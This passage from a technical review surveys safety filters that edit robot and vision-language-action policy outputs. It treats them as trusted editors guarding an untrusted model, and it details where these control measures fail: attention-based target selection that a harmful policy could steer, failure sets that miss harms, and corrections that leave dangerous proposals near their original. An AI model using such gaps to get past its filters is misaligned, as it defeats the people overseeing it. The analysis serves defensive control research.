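With *A* = 1, a proposal of 0.9 and a correction of −0.25 give 0.4. The factor of 2 lets the editor reverse even the most extreme proposal. When no obstacle is near, the editor can output a correction of zero to leave the proposal unchanged.

Yu and colleagues trained the editor to reduce future violations while losing as little task performance as possible. They measured that loss by how much worse the edited action was expected to be for the task than the original, and counted it as zero if the edit was an improvement. In some tasks, this worked better than measuring how far the edit moved the control values. On a racetrack with obstacles, an editor trained to keep those values close to the originals made almost no progress. A large change in steering can do less damage to a racing line than a small one. But measuring loss by task performance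 requires an estimate of what is good for the task, which a weak editor may not have. A barrier function can work without that estimate.

The researchers tested SEditor on 12 navigation tasks and two racing tasks, allowing an average of one violation every 2,000 steps. They scored each method by multiplying its task performance, relative to a learner with no safety limits, by a penalty for exceeding the allowed rate. SEditor averaged 1.10 over the 14 tasks. The next-best method, a single policy with a network twice as large, averaged 0.67, and the unconstrained learner averaged 0.03. SEditor could score above 1 because it sometimes did better at the task than the unconstrained learner.

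In a variant of SEditor, the second policy output a whole new action instead of a correction to the first policy's proposal. Like the original editor, it received the proposal and could produce the same actions, but it performed clearly worse on the navigation tasks. Most proposals needed little or no change, and a network that adds corrections starts out making only small changes. This supports editing over replacement, at least when the editor has to be trained.

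The safety level, however, is far below what a household robot needs. At Helix 02's rate of 200 joint targets a second, one violation every 2,000 steps would be one every ten seconds. SEditor also learns what is dangerous by causing violations, so it must train in a simulator or somewhere it can do no damage. The violation rate is an average, and it sometimes rose above the target rate during training.

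Yu and colleagues train the proposer and editor together, so the editor learns to correct a proposer that is adapting to it. They note that even a pretrained proposer can't stay frozen, because the best proposals change as the editor changes. The experiments therefore do not show how well the editor would correct an untrusted proposer, such as a model that someone else had trained or one that intended harm. They also do not test a weak editor, since the two networks appear to be of similar size.

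FAITH, which uses the same propose-and-correct design, partly addresses this by training the filter on random proposals as well as real ones. In two simple simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues froze a trained filter and trained a new policy with it, and the pair did about as well as the original pair. The filter can therefore be reused with a new policy, although that policy still had to learn to work with it.

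In 4,096 simulated walks, an unfiltered humanoid kept out of areas reserved for people 80.37% of the time. With FAITH, a learned filter, it did so 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. A hand-designed barrier function was as safe but kept only 90% of the reward, though it corrected an already trained policy, whereas FAITH's policy had trained with the filter in place. When the researchers shoved the robot at the start of each run, FAITH's safety fell to 85.45%. They also demonstrated FAITH on a real humanoid but didn't measure how often it failed.

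### KNOWS, a filter for vision-language-action models

A filter that keeps a robot hand away from objects has to make an exception for the object the robot is supposed to pick up. Earlier filters for VLA models used a separate vision-language model to distinguish targets from obstacles, but this was so slow that they did it only once, at the start of a task. If an obstacle then moved, the filter still kept the hand away from the obstacle's old position.

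*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called KNOWS that gets this information from the policy itself. VLA models contain many *attention heads*, components that weigh how much each part of the input matters to the next output. Park and colleagues found that a few heads in the VLA model π0.5 concentrate on the object the robot is about to approach. They chose one of these heads after recording every head in four trial runs.

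At each control step, KNOWS does the following:

1. π0.5 supplies a proposed movement of the hand.
2. A small vision model finds every movable object. KNOWS encloses each one in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that it fits at the start and moves with the object.
3. KNOWS adds up the chosen head's attention over recent camera frames and takes the object with the most attention for its size as the target. If no object is clearly ahead, it treats everything as an obstacle.
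4. A barrier function finds the hand movement closest to the proposal that stays clear of every object except the target.

The margin is the gap between the hand's ellipsoid and the obstacle's, measured along a line between them:

*h* = distance between centres − reach of the hand − reach of the obstacle

If the centres of the hand and a vase are 30 centimetres apart, and the two reach 8 and 7 centimetres towards each other, the gap is 15 centimetres. KNOWS lets the gap shrink by at most a fixed fraction in each step. It runs at 20 steps a second, so a fraction of one tenth would allow 1.5 centimetres per step, or 0.3 metres per second, the same as the limit of 2*d* for a gap of 0.15 metres.

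The whole process takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available. The vision model takes 19 milliseconds, and reading the attention takes less than one. KNOWS would be about ten times too slow for a robot like Helix 02, which needs new joint targets every five milliseconds.

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles. They compared it with the unfiltered policy and with a filter that knew the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. They also added a level of their own in which an obstacle moves into the robot's way. The averages over the four groups of tasks are:

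| Obstacle | Filter | Task completed | Collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | None | 55% | 88% | 12% |
| | Fixed at start | 73% | 18% | 63% |
| | KNOWS | 68% | 24% | 60% |
| Still, in the robot's path | None | 58% | 77% | 20% |
| | Fixed at start | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| | KNOWS | 71% | 31% | 54% |
| Moving | None | 69% | 76% | 21% |
| | Fixed at start | 64% | 71% | 26% |
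| | KNOWS | 69% | 27% | 56% |

With moving obstacles, KNOWS raised the share of safe runs from 24% to 73% and kept almost all of the policy's task performance. With still obstacles, it also increased the share of completed tasks, probably because knocking things over had been causing failures. The policy lost more of its performance on longer tasks. In the group with the longest tasks, success with moving obstacles fell from 63.5% to 45.5%, which is 72% of the original rate.

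These figures do not show that reading the policy's attention caused the improvement, because KNOWS, unlike the fixed filter, also tracks every object at every step. With still obstacles, where tracking adds little, KNOWS had somewhat more collisions than the fixed filter. Testing a version that tracked objects but took the target from a source other than the policy's attention would have settled whether reading attention helped.

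The filter uses a barrier function, but more than a quarter of runs with moving obstacles still ended in a collision. The mathematical guarantee does not cover this system. KNOWS protects only the robot's hand, so an elbow can still hit something. The vision model can lose an object or misjudge its shape, and the separate controller that turns hand movements into joint movements may not follow them exactly. Park and colleagues also simplify the barrier condition and describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

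### When the filter relies on the model it guards

The safety proof for Simplex holds regardless of how the untrusted controller chooses its commands. The protection in KNOWS does depend on the untrusted model, because the filter uses that model's attention to determine which object to leave unprotected.

Even an unintentional error by the policy can make KNOWS fail. Suppose a user asks for a cup and the policy misidentifies a glass vase as the cup. KNOWS infers the target from the policy's attention, so it removes the vase from its list of obstacles and lets the hand reach it at full speed. A filter that identified the target independently might have protected the vase.

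Park and colleagues' own data suggest that the signal is least reliable when the policy is about to fail, which is when it matters most. In 80 runs of the longer tasks, they measured how strongly the chosen head attended to the correct object early in the run. When a successful run and a failed run were compared at random, the successful one had the higher value 89% of the time. This makes attention a useful warning of failure, as the researchers say. But it also means that attention is less likely to be on the right object before a failure, so the filter is more likely to exempt the wrong object or none at all.

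The problem is more serious if the model may intend harm. Park and colleagues chose the head based on its behavior while π0.5 did ordinary tasks, and they give no reason why attention and movement must stay connected in a model with other aims or after further training. A trusted filter should not depend on the model it guards to determine which objects to leave unprotected.

An editor could avoid this by taking the target from the user's instruction. A trusted vision-language model is too slow to identify the target 20 times a second, but the target usually changes only a few times in a task, and a fast tracker can follow it in between. The editor could then check this target against the policy's attention. If the two disagreed, the filter would treat both objects as obstacles, as KNOWS already does when the attention is unclear. The robot would stop more often, but the untrusted model could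 only add to the list of protected objects.

### Harms outside the failure set

Each of these filters prevents only the failures that its designers described. KNOWS changes how the hand moves but passes the command to open or close the gripper unaltered. The robot could therefore crush an egg or drop a glass and the filter would not prevent it, since neither is a collision with an obstacle.

FAITH has a different gap because it protects people only inside the areas reserved for them. Zhang and colleagues define safety as keeping every part of the robot out of those areas, and they don't count a fall by itself as unsafe. After a hard shove, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected area. This is sensible if the only person in the room is inside that area, but if a child is sitting on the other side, the filter does nothing to steer the fall away from the child. It also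 doesn't account for how hard the robot hits someone, because it measures only how far the robot enters the area.

Krasowski and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most work in the field dealt with keeping a machine stable or steering it to a goal without entering a forbidden region. They pointed out that real safety rules are often more complicated, such as the rule to wait at a red light and move off promptly when it turns green. Engineers can express some of these rules mathematically, but checking them usually takes more computing time.

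Adding rules doesn't help if the filter lacks the information to apply them. KNOWS represents an object by its position and shape, so it cannot distinguish a kettle of boiling water from an empty one. The filter can't apply a rule against tilting a full kettle over a person until someone adds the kettle's contents to the state *s*. Until then, every version of the filter must treat tilting a full kettle and tilting an empty one alike. Even a perfect filter passes every action that its failure set allows, including pouring the water on the person.

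## Detecting a dangerous action and choosing a safer one

An editor has to detect that a proposed action is dangerous and choose a safe replacement. A control barrier function does both with one inequality that separates dangerous commands from safe ones, and projection picks the safe command nearest to the proposed one. Many harms have no such inequality, because engineers can't easily specify which arm movements will topple a glass or spill an open bag of sweets. The editor then has to predict the outcome with a learned model or a simulator, and a model that is good at detecting danger can still be almost useless for choosing a safe replacement.

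### Latent safety filters

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposed *latent safety filters* for harms that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations. The filter uses a *world model*, a network that learns from recordings how a scene changes after each action. The world model compresses the camera images into a vector *z* and predicts the next vector, *z*′. Unlike a latent command, which instructs another network, *z* describes the situation.

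People first label recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier *ℓ*(*z*) learns from the labels to output a positive number for safe scenes and a negative one for failures. A second network then learns the value

*V*(*z*) = the smaller of *ℓ*(*z*) and the highest *V*(*z*′) that any action can reach

This is the same worst future margin that defines the safe set in control engineering, but it comes from the world model's predictions instead of equations of motion. A third network, the safety policy, learns which action keeps *V* highest. The filter passes a proposed action if the predicted *V* stays above a threshold, and otherwise uses the safety policy's action.

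In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe, completed runs from 64% to 80%. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They had trained its policy on a bag with a sealed opening, so the arm often lifted the open bag by the wrong end. Over 15 runs per condition, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make that policy worse.

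The filter's protection depends on the recordings used to train its world model. When the researchers trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter treated states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could have saved the car. Mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one is more dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, point out that these filters rely on predicted futures, and a world model can predict a safe outcome for a situation it has never encountered.

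### Sixteen proposals and an exact simulator

The Skittles test measured the whole filter, so it doesn't show how well *V* could compare several actions in the same situation. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured that ability separately. A VLA model's output is partly random, so the same images and instruction can produce different *action chunks*, short runs of continuous controls that a policy proposes at once. In these experiments, a chunk contained ten actions and lasted half a second. The robot carried out five of the ten actions before the policy proposed a new chunk.

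To predict what each chunk would do, Bolla used the same simulator in which the robot was acting. The predictions were therefore exact. At each decision, the filter works as follows:

1. It saves the state of the simulator, runs the policy's first chunk and restores the state.
2. If the chunk breaks no safety rule, the robot carries it out.
3. Otherwise, the filter simulates 15 other chunks from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations.
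4. If all 16 chunks are unsafe, it also simulates two fallback motions. One lifts the hand by about 2 centimetres, and the other lifts it while moving it about 1.2 centimetres away from the nearest object it should not touch. The filter uses a fallback if it causes fewer violations.

A run counts as unsafe if the robot moves an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 millimetres, presses on anything with more than 200 newtons, hits itself, or tilts a carried object too far. The untrusted model generates the extra chunks, but they are more useful than a second answer from an untrusted model usually is, because the simulator checks each one.

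Bolla tested π0.5 and two other VLA models on the LIBERO household tasks, and π0.5 alone on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered conditions. The filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, safety rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. Task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%, so usefulness was 94%. The weakest result came from another model, π0-FAST, whose safety on LIBERO-10 rose from 40.4% to only 63.4%. Even perfect half-second predictions can't make a policy safe if it keeps getting into situations it can't safely get out of.

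### Why a critic can detect danger without seeing the action

A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so Bolla also trained six *critics*, networks that estimate the probability that a chunk will break a safety rule. They learned from simulator results for all 16 chunks at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the chunk along with information about the scene, such as images or exact object positions. The sixth received only the state of the scene.

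*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures their performance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Pooled AUROC compares cases from different decisions, while within-decision AUROC compares only the 16 chunks proposed in one state.

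| Critic | Pooled AUROC | Within-decision AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five critics that receive the chunk | 0.778 to 0.864 | 0.551 to 0.560 |
| One critic that receives only the state | 0.864 | 0.5 |

The critic without access to the chunk matched the best of the others on the pooled measure. An invented example shows how this can happen. In one state, the hand is far from any object, and all 16 chunks are safe. In another, the hand is wedged against a vase, and 15 of the 16 chunks are dangerous. A critic scores every chunk 0.1 in the first state and 0.9 in the second. The 15 dangerous chunks and 17 safe ones can be paired in 15 × 17 = 255 ways. The critic orders 240 of these pairs correctly and ties on 15, so its pooled AUROC is 247.5 ÷ 255, or 0.97. But it can't identify the one safe chunk beside the vase.

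Bolla's data resemble this example. Only 1,641 training decisions, fewer than 4%, were *contested*, meaning that some of the 16 chunks were safe and others were not. In the rest, the state alone determined whether the chunks were safe. A high pooled score therefore shows that a critic can recognise a dangerous situation, which is useful for stopping a robot or calling a person, but not that it can choose an action.

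The critics helped a little in choosing a safer action. At 104 contested test decisions where the policy's first chunk was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe chunk 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick. The exact simulator would always find a safe one, so the critic closed a little over a quarter of the gap between a random pick and the simulator. Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. One of them, Cosmos Policy, generates video of what will happen next, and its predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 millimetres. Assuming that nothing moved gave an error of 5.8 millimetres. Both errors are larger than the 5-millimetre movement that the safety rule forbids.

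These results may partly reflect the training data, which contained few contested decisions, all from one policy. When Bolla retrained critics with more contested decisions, their ranking improved slightly, but they did not pick a safe chunk detectably more often. *DiVeR* (2026) describes a method that concentrates training on states where the choice of action matters most, such as the moment before a grasp. Critics trained this way might rank better, but Bolla did not test the method.

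An experiment on a real robot was more encouraging, showing that a learned critic can improve the choice of action. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on 150 successful and 203 failed attempts to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. At each step, the policy proposed 50 actions and the critic scored them. Choosing higher-scoring actions generally led to more runs that were safe and successful, though choosing the action with the tenth-highest score worked best. The critic may have helped because even a slight preference for safer actions adds up over many steps.

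However, the highest-scoring action did worse than this pattern would predict. Jang and colleagues attribute this to unusual actions, which the critic may score highly because it has seen few like them. This is a serious problem for an editor, since the obvious way to use a critic is to take its highest-scoring action. The study had only 20 trials per setting and did not measure ranking within a single state, so it doesn't directly contradict Bolla's result.

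### Millimetre errors

An exact simulator is also useful only if it starts from the right state. To find out how accurate that state must be, Bolla added small random errors to the object positions given to the filter. On LIBERO-Spatial, a group of tasks with varied object layouts, the filter still detected danger almost as well with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, with an AUROC of 0.95. But it chose a safe chunk in only 61% of contested decisions, down from 100%, where random choice would have given 28%. Choosing requires more accuracy than detection because the chunks start from the same place and may differ only in whether the hand pushes a cup by 4 millimetres or by 6.

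In complete runs, a position error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10, though the LIBERO-10 loss is statistically uncertain. If the error alone put an object more than 5 millimetres from its starting point, the filter treated its rule as already broken and couldn't flag a new violation. This caused part of the loss. Without it, the losses were 39% on LIBERO-Spatial and 21% on LIBERO-10.

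A vision system's typical accuracy does not reliably predict how well the filter will work with it. Bolla trained a network to read object positions from images. For objects unrelated to the task, its median error was 0.56 millimetres, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 millimetres. It was less accurate for the objects the robot was handling. The filter lost 6.5 percentage points more safety with this network than with random errors of about the same median size. Errors in physical properties also affect the filter. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction harmed the choice of chunk more than a position error of over 9 millimetres. A household robot is unlikely to have friction estimates that precise for every plate and tabletop.

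The simulator is also too slow. The robot needs a decision every quarter of a second, but the filter took an average of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the first chunk was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it wasn't. A faster computer might solve this. The harder problem is that Bolla's filter could save and restore the exact state of the world, which nobody can do in a real kitchen. Bolla, an independent researcher working alone, ran all the experiments in simulation, so the size of the effects on a physical robot is unknown.

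### Fallbacks without ranking

Much of the safety gain for π0.5 did not depend on ranking the policy's proposals. Bolla ran the filter with each of its two parts switched off. Subtracting the reported losses from the full gains gives these increases in the share of safe runs, in percentage points:

| Version of the filter | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallbacks | 11.5 | 23.5 |
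| Ranking only | 5.7 | 14.0 |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 | 20.0 |

Two crude movements, each lasting a quarter of a second, improved safety more than a perfect ranking of 16 proposals from a capable policy, mainly because the policy often proposed nothing safe. At 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where its first chunk was unsafe, even 64 proposals did not include a safe one. The crude movements reduced task success on LIBERO-10 slightly more, by 7 points instead of 5. Bolla did not repeat the comparison with the other two policies.

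Bolla also tested editing on 171 decisions at which all 64 proposals were unsafe. Making small changes to the policy's first chunk produced at least one safe edit in 76.6% of cases, while sampling another 64 proposals from the policy produced a safe one in only 6.4%. Over whole runs, however, using the edits in place of the fallback motions did not make the robot any safer, so the crude fallbacks were already good enough.

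The version without ranking shows that the editor may have to compare only three movements, and a short lift is much easier to predict than a complicated grasp. But this version still used the exact simulator to decide whether the first chunk was dangerous and whether a fallback would be better, so it doesn't show that a robot can do without accurate predictions.

### Written safety rules

The safety rules in Bolla's filter were fixed, but a household robot may need to avoid a wine bottle one day and a laptop the next. Giving the rule to the policy as an instruction is unreliable. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) show that π0.5, after being instructed not to hit or grasp any object, still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a latent safety filter that lets users change what counts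 as a failure while the robot is running. Users choose a scene, and the filter treats similar scenes as failures. Tabbara and colleagues built a filter that accepts a written rule such as "avoid the wine bottle".

The critic receives the rule as part of its description of the situation, so the same action can get a different score when the rule changes. In one version, the critic receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, along with a list of ones and zeros that marks which objects to avoid. In the other, the vision-language part of π0.5 processes the camera images, the written rule and the robot's own position together and produces 968 vectors, which the filter averages into one vector *z*. The critic then estimates *Q*(*z*, *a*), the worst safety margin to expect if the robot takes action *a* now and acts as safely as it can afterwards.

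If the score is too low, the filter generates 100 or 200 alternative actions, depending on the task, and picks the one closest to the proposed action from those the critic accepts. This is an approximate form of projection, and it uses the critic both to detect dangerous actions and to choose safer ones. If the critic accepts none of the alternatives, the filter uses an action from a safety policy trained along with the critic.

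Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on 50 scenes per task. Simple hand-written controllers, which ignored the safety rules, supplied the proposals. In the wiping task, success is the share of dirt removed.

| Task | Filter input | Task success | Runs with a collision | Steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | No filter | 100% | 76% | – |
| | Full state | 60% | 46% | 9% |
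| | Cameras | 40% | 46% | 18% |
| Wiping a table | No filter | 62% | 84% | – |
| | Full state | 9% | 48% | 19% |
| | Cameras | 6% | 72% | 13% |

The filter prevented some collisions but made the controller much less useful. With cameras, the controller kept 40% of its usefulness in the first task and about 10% in the second, and the robot still often hit the objects it was supposed to avoid. Exact object positions helped, but collisions remained common, so poor vision can't be the only cause. In the wiping task, using a separate filter for each object, also with exact positions, reduced collisions to 18%. Using a single critic for every rule therefore also contributed to the collisions in that task.

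The recorded failures show that a filter can detect a dangerous action without choosing a good replacement. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter often detected the danger but steered the arm away from one and into the other. In other runs, the arm jittered in front of an obstacle because the controller kept proposing the same blocked movement. In a third task, the rule specified which coloured block to pick up next. With cameras and three blocks, the robot picked up the blocks in the right order in 80% of runs but completed the stack in only 52%. Many failures occurred because the filter had moved the gripper to the correct block but in a pose that made grasping it impossible.

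To test whether the rule had an effect, the researchers sent the arm towards either a forbidden object or a permitted one. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects that the filter had not trained on, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the rule barely affected which object the arm touched. The filter transferred better in the stacking task. With new colours, the share of correctly ordered runs stayed at about 80% for three blocks, but fell from 64% to 44% for four. The filter learned only a few kinds of rule, so a user could name a new object to avoid but couldn't introduce a rule about heat or spilling.

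Each kind of rule still needed a formula during training. Even for the camera version, the simulator supplied the distance to the forbidden object. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could replace the formula by judging images. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. A critic trained on such labels would learn to rate many failures as safe.

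### What the editor's vector leaves out

Averaging 968 vectors into one may discard details that a safety decision needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this problem in a simulated maze. It used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push on a ball was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the planner's vector classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder, the network that turns images into vectors, had left it out of the vector. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

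Mootz and colleagues set every filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter on the planner's vector met that target overall but accepted 15% of the dangers caused by the block, so the overall rate was again misleading. It also refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the filter with its own encoder. In full runs, the ball reached 39% of its goals with the first filter and 72% with either the second filter or no filter. The study covers one simple maze, but it adds a practical reason for an editor not to rely on the untrusted model's representation of the world. Tabbara and colleagues' filter would do so if it guarded π0.5, because it uses π0.5's encoder.

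### Prediction or a good fallback

Someone editing code can run the original and edited versions from the same starting point, compare the results and try again. Bolla's simulator let a robot editor do the same, but on some tasks most of the benefit disappeared when object positions were wrong by three millimetres. To choose among similar movements, a weaker editor therefore must accurately predict the physical result of each one from the robot's current state, but it doesn't need to be as capable as the policy. A physics engine with good sensors could be enough, whereas a much more intelligent model would be inadequate if it misjudged distances by a centimetre.

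Alternatively, a good enough fallback would make ranking unnecessary. This is more realistic for an arm fixed to a table, which can usually lift its hand or stop, than for a humanoid in mid-stride.

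## Editing continuous controls when the harm cannot be specified

An editor can rank actions by danger only if it has a safety rule or a model that predicts harm. For some harms, nobody has either. In those cases, the editor can treat every command the same way, without deciding which ones are suspicious. It can pull each action towards behaviour that people trust, or limit the size of all commands in advance so that no sequence of them brings the machine to a dangerous state.

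### Partial diffusion

*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun et al., 2023) develops *partial diffusion* for people who steer robots by remote control. A human pilot proposes each movement, and a program called the copilot corrects it without knowing where the pilot wants to go. In trusted editing, the untrusted model would be the pilot and the editor would be the copilot.

The copilot is a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise. Yoneda and colleagues recorded successful runs by expert controllers, added increasing amounts of random noise to the actions and trained the network to undo this. When the network starts from pure noise, it generates a new action like the recorded ones. To correct a pilot, it starts from a partly noisy version of the pilot's action:

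1. The pilot proposes an action *a*.
2. The copilot adds noise in *k* small steps, out of the *K* = 50 that would erase the action completely.
3. The network removes the noise in *k* steps, taking the current state of the machine into account.
4. The machine carries out the result.

After step 2, the action has become

noisy action = √*ᾱ* × *a* + √(1 − *ᾱ*) × noise

where *ᾱ* is the share of the signal's variance that survives. The *forward diffusion ratio*, *γ* = *k*/*K*, sets the strength of the correction. At 0 the action passes unchanged. At 1 nothing of the proposal remains, and the copilot produces an action of its own. In between, the noise hides the details of the proposal but leaves its rough direction, and the network fills in the details from trusted behaviour.

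### What happens to an unusual action

Suppose an action is a single number, and trusted actions in the current state follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The untrusted model proposes 3, a value that only about one trusted action in 740 exceeds. Adding noise multiplies the signal by √*ᾱ*. An ideal denoiser multiplies it by √*ᾱ* again, because that gives the best estimate of a standard normal value from its noisy copy. Therefore

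expected edited action = *ᾱ* × proposed action

The result also varies at random, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *ᾱ*²).

The last column of the table below is for a different case, where the trusted demonstrators always steered around a vase, going right (+1) or left (−1) equally often. It gives the probability that editing changes a proposal to go right into an instruction to go left.

| Signal variance that survives | A proposal of 3 becomes, on average | Standard deviation | Right becomes left |
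|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 45% |

The copilot shrinks an unusual skilful action as much as a harmful one. A steering command of 3 might swerve a car around a child or into one, and when half the variance survives, both become 1.5 on average. But the copilot takes the state into account, so it will mostly keep a hard swerve if the demonstrations include drivers who swerved around children, because hard swerves are then normal in that state. The loss is therefore greatest for good actions that the demonstrators never took, which are a large part of a stronger model's value.

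The correction is also proportional, so in this idealised case a proposal of 30 becomes 15, which is still far outside anything the demonstrators did. Partial diffusion needs a separate cap on the size of the proposal to prevent this.

### The bound on the change

Yoneda and colleagues do give a mathematical limit on how far the copilot can move an action. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

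‖edited − proposed‖² ≤ *σ*²(*Cσ*² + *d* + 2√(−*d* log *δ*) − 2 log *δ*)

where *σ* is the noise level at which the copilot stops adding noise, *d* is the number of controls and *C* limits the size of the network's noise estimates. For two controls, with *C* = 2 and *δ* = 0.05, the edited action stays within 0.36 of the proposal at *σ* = 0.1 and within 1.83 at *σ* = 0.5. If each control runs from −1 to 1, no two actions are more than 2.83 apart, so the second figure is already a weak promise. The formula comes from work on image editing with a slightly different way of adding noise, and Yoneda and colleagues use it as a guide to their own method.

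The bound protects the pilot's authority by guaranteeing that a small amount of noise changes a proposal only slightly. A harmful proposal therefore also stays close to what it was.

### Results with clumsy pilots

Yoneda and colleagues tested the copilot on four simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land on a pad whose position only the pilot knows. In Lunar Reacher, it must fly to a point above the ground. The researchers made imperfect pilots by corrupting an expert controller. In Lunar Lander, for example, the noisy pilot replaced 30% of the expert's actions with random ones, and the laggy pilot repeated its previous action 85% of the time. These were the results with *γ* = 0.4 (crashes include flying out of bounds):

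| Task | Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Noisy | 21% | 68% | 28% | 8% |
| | Laggy | 21% | 75% | 77% | 10% |
| | Random | 0% | 25% | 100% | 19% |
| | Expert | 78% | 79% | 12% | 8% |
| Lunar Reacher | Noisy | 14% | 45% | 77% | 38% |
| | Laggy | 31% | 55% | 69% | 31% |
| | Random | 4% | 22% | 95% | 59% |
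| | Expert | 49% | 55% | 44% | 32% |

The random pilot contributes nothing useful, and its success rate with the copilot is close to the copilot's rate when noise erases the proposal entirely. By this measure, the copilot alone lands on the pad in Lunar Lander about a quarter of the time. The noisy pilot alone lands there 21% of the time, and the two together do so 68% of the time, because the pilot indicates where to land while the copilot handles the flying. Trusted editing is meant to combine abilities in a similar way, although here the editor is the better flier.

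The copilot also helped people. Seventeen volunteers landed successfully in 2% of attempts without it and 32% with it, and their crash rate fell from 98% to 61%. Using a real robot arm, 14 volunteers placed a disk on one of two posts in 89% of attempts without the copilot and 100% with it, and the copilot reduced the number of steps they took by about a third.

Too much correction makes the copilot ignore the pilot. As *γ* rises, success first increases and then falls. In a simple navigation task with one goal on the left and one on the right, a pilot who always wanted to go left ended up at each goal about equally often when *γ* was near 1. The best value also differs between tasks. Yoneda and colleagues used 0.2 instead of 0.4 for pushing a block into one of two zones. Even at 0.2, the copilot reduced the expert's success from 99% to 95%. That expert had supplied the demonstrations, so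 a pilot with skills missing from them would probably lose more.

No pilot in these tests was trying to crash. The closest test used a pilot that acted at random, and the copilot cut that pilot's crashes in Lunar Lander by four fifths. But random actions don't build on each other the way a deliberate sequence can.

Partial diffusion is also slow, because the network runs once for every denoising step. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a network to go from the proposed action to the corrected one in a single step. In Lunar Lander, this took 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 19 for partial diffusion. A robot like Helix 02, with five milliseconds between joint targets, could use the one-step method but not partial diffusion. The one-step copilot did better with three of the four kinds of imperfect pilot, but worse with the fourth, which moved too slowly. In a simulated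 task that involved plugging in a charger with half a millimetre of clearance, partial diffusion never succeeded at any of ten noise settings.

### GLOVES, a copilot that leaves ordinary actions alone

A copilot that edits every action also disturbs the good ones. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out that constant correction limits the pilot and may reduce performance. In *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe GLOVES, which they designed for robot policies instead of human pilots. It edits only the action chunks that look unlike an expert's.

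GLOVES uses *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion. A network learns a velocity for every point between random noise and expert actions, and following these velocities leads from random noise to an action. GLOVES trains this network on camera images and expert actions, without information about the goal. The robot's policy interprets the task, and GLOVES receives information about the goal only through that policy's proposal.

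To decide whether to edit a chunk, GLOVES follows the velocities backwards for one step to estimate the noise that would have produced it. The score *s* is the squared length of that noise vector. GLOVES then compares *s* with the scores of *n* expert chunks that it did not train on:

*p* = (1 + number of expert chunks that score at least *s*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

GLOVES edits the proposal if *p* is at most 0.005. With 999 expert chunks, this happens when no more than four of them score at least as high as the proposal. If trusted actions follow a standard normal distribution, as before, and the flow is ideal, GLOVES edits an action of 3 but leaves one of 2.7 unchanged.

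GLOVES offers two ways to make the edit, GRIP and LIFT. GRIP adds noise to the proposal and lets the expert flow remove it, as in partial diffusion, but at every step it also pulls the result back towards the original proposal. LIFT learns a second flow from recordings of the policy it corrects. At each step, it moves the action by the difference between the velocity this flow gives for the original proposal and a velocity shifted towards the expert flow, so it doesn't need to add noise to the proposal first. However, LIFT assumes that the policy will keep behaving as it did in the recordings, which is a poor assumption about a model that may intend harm.

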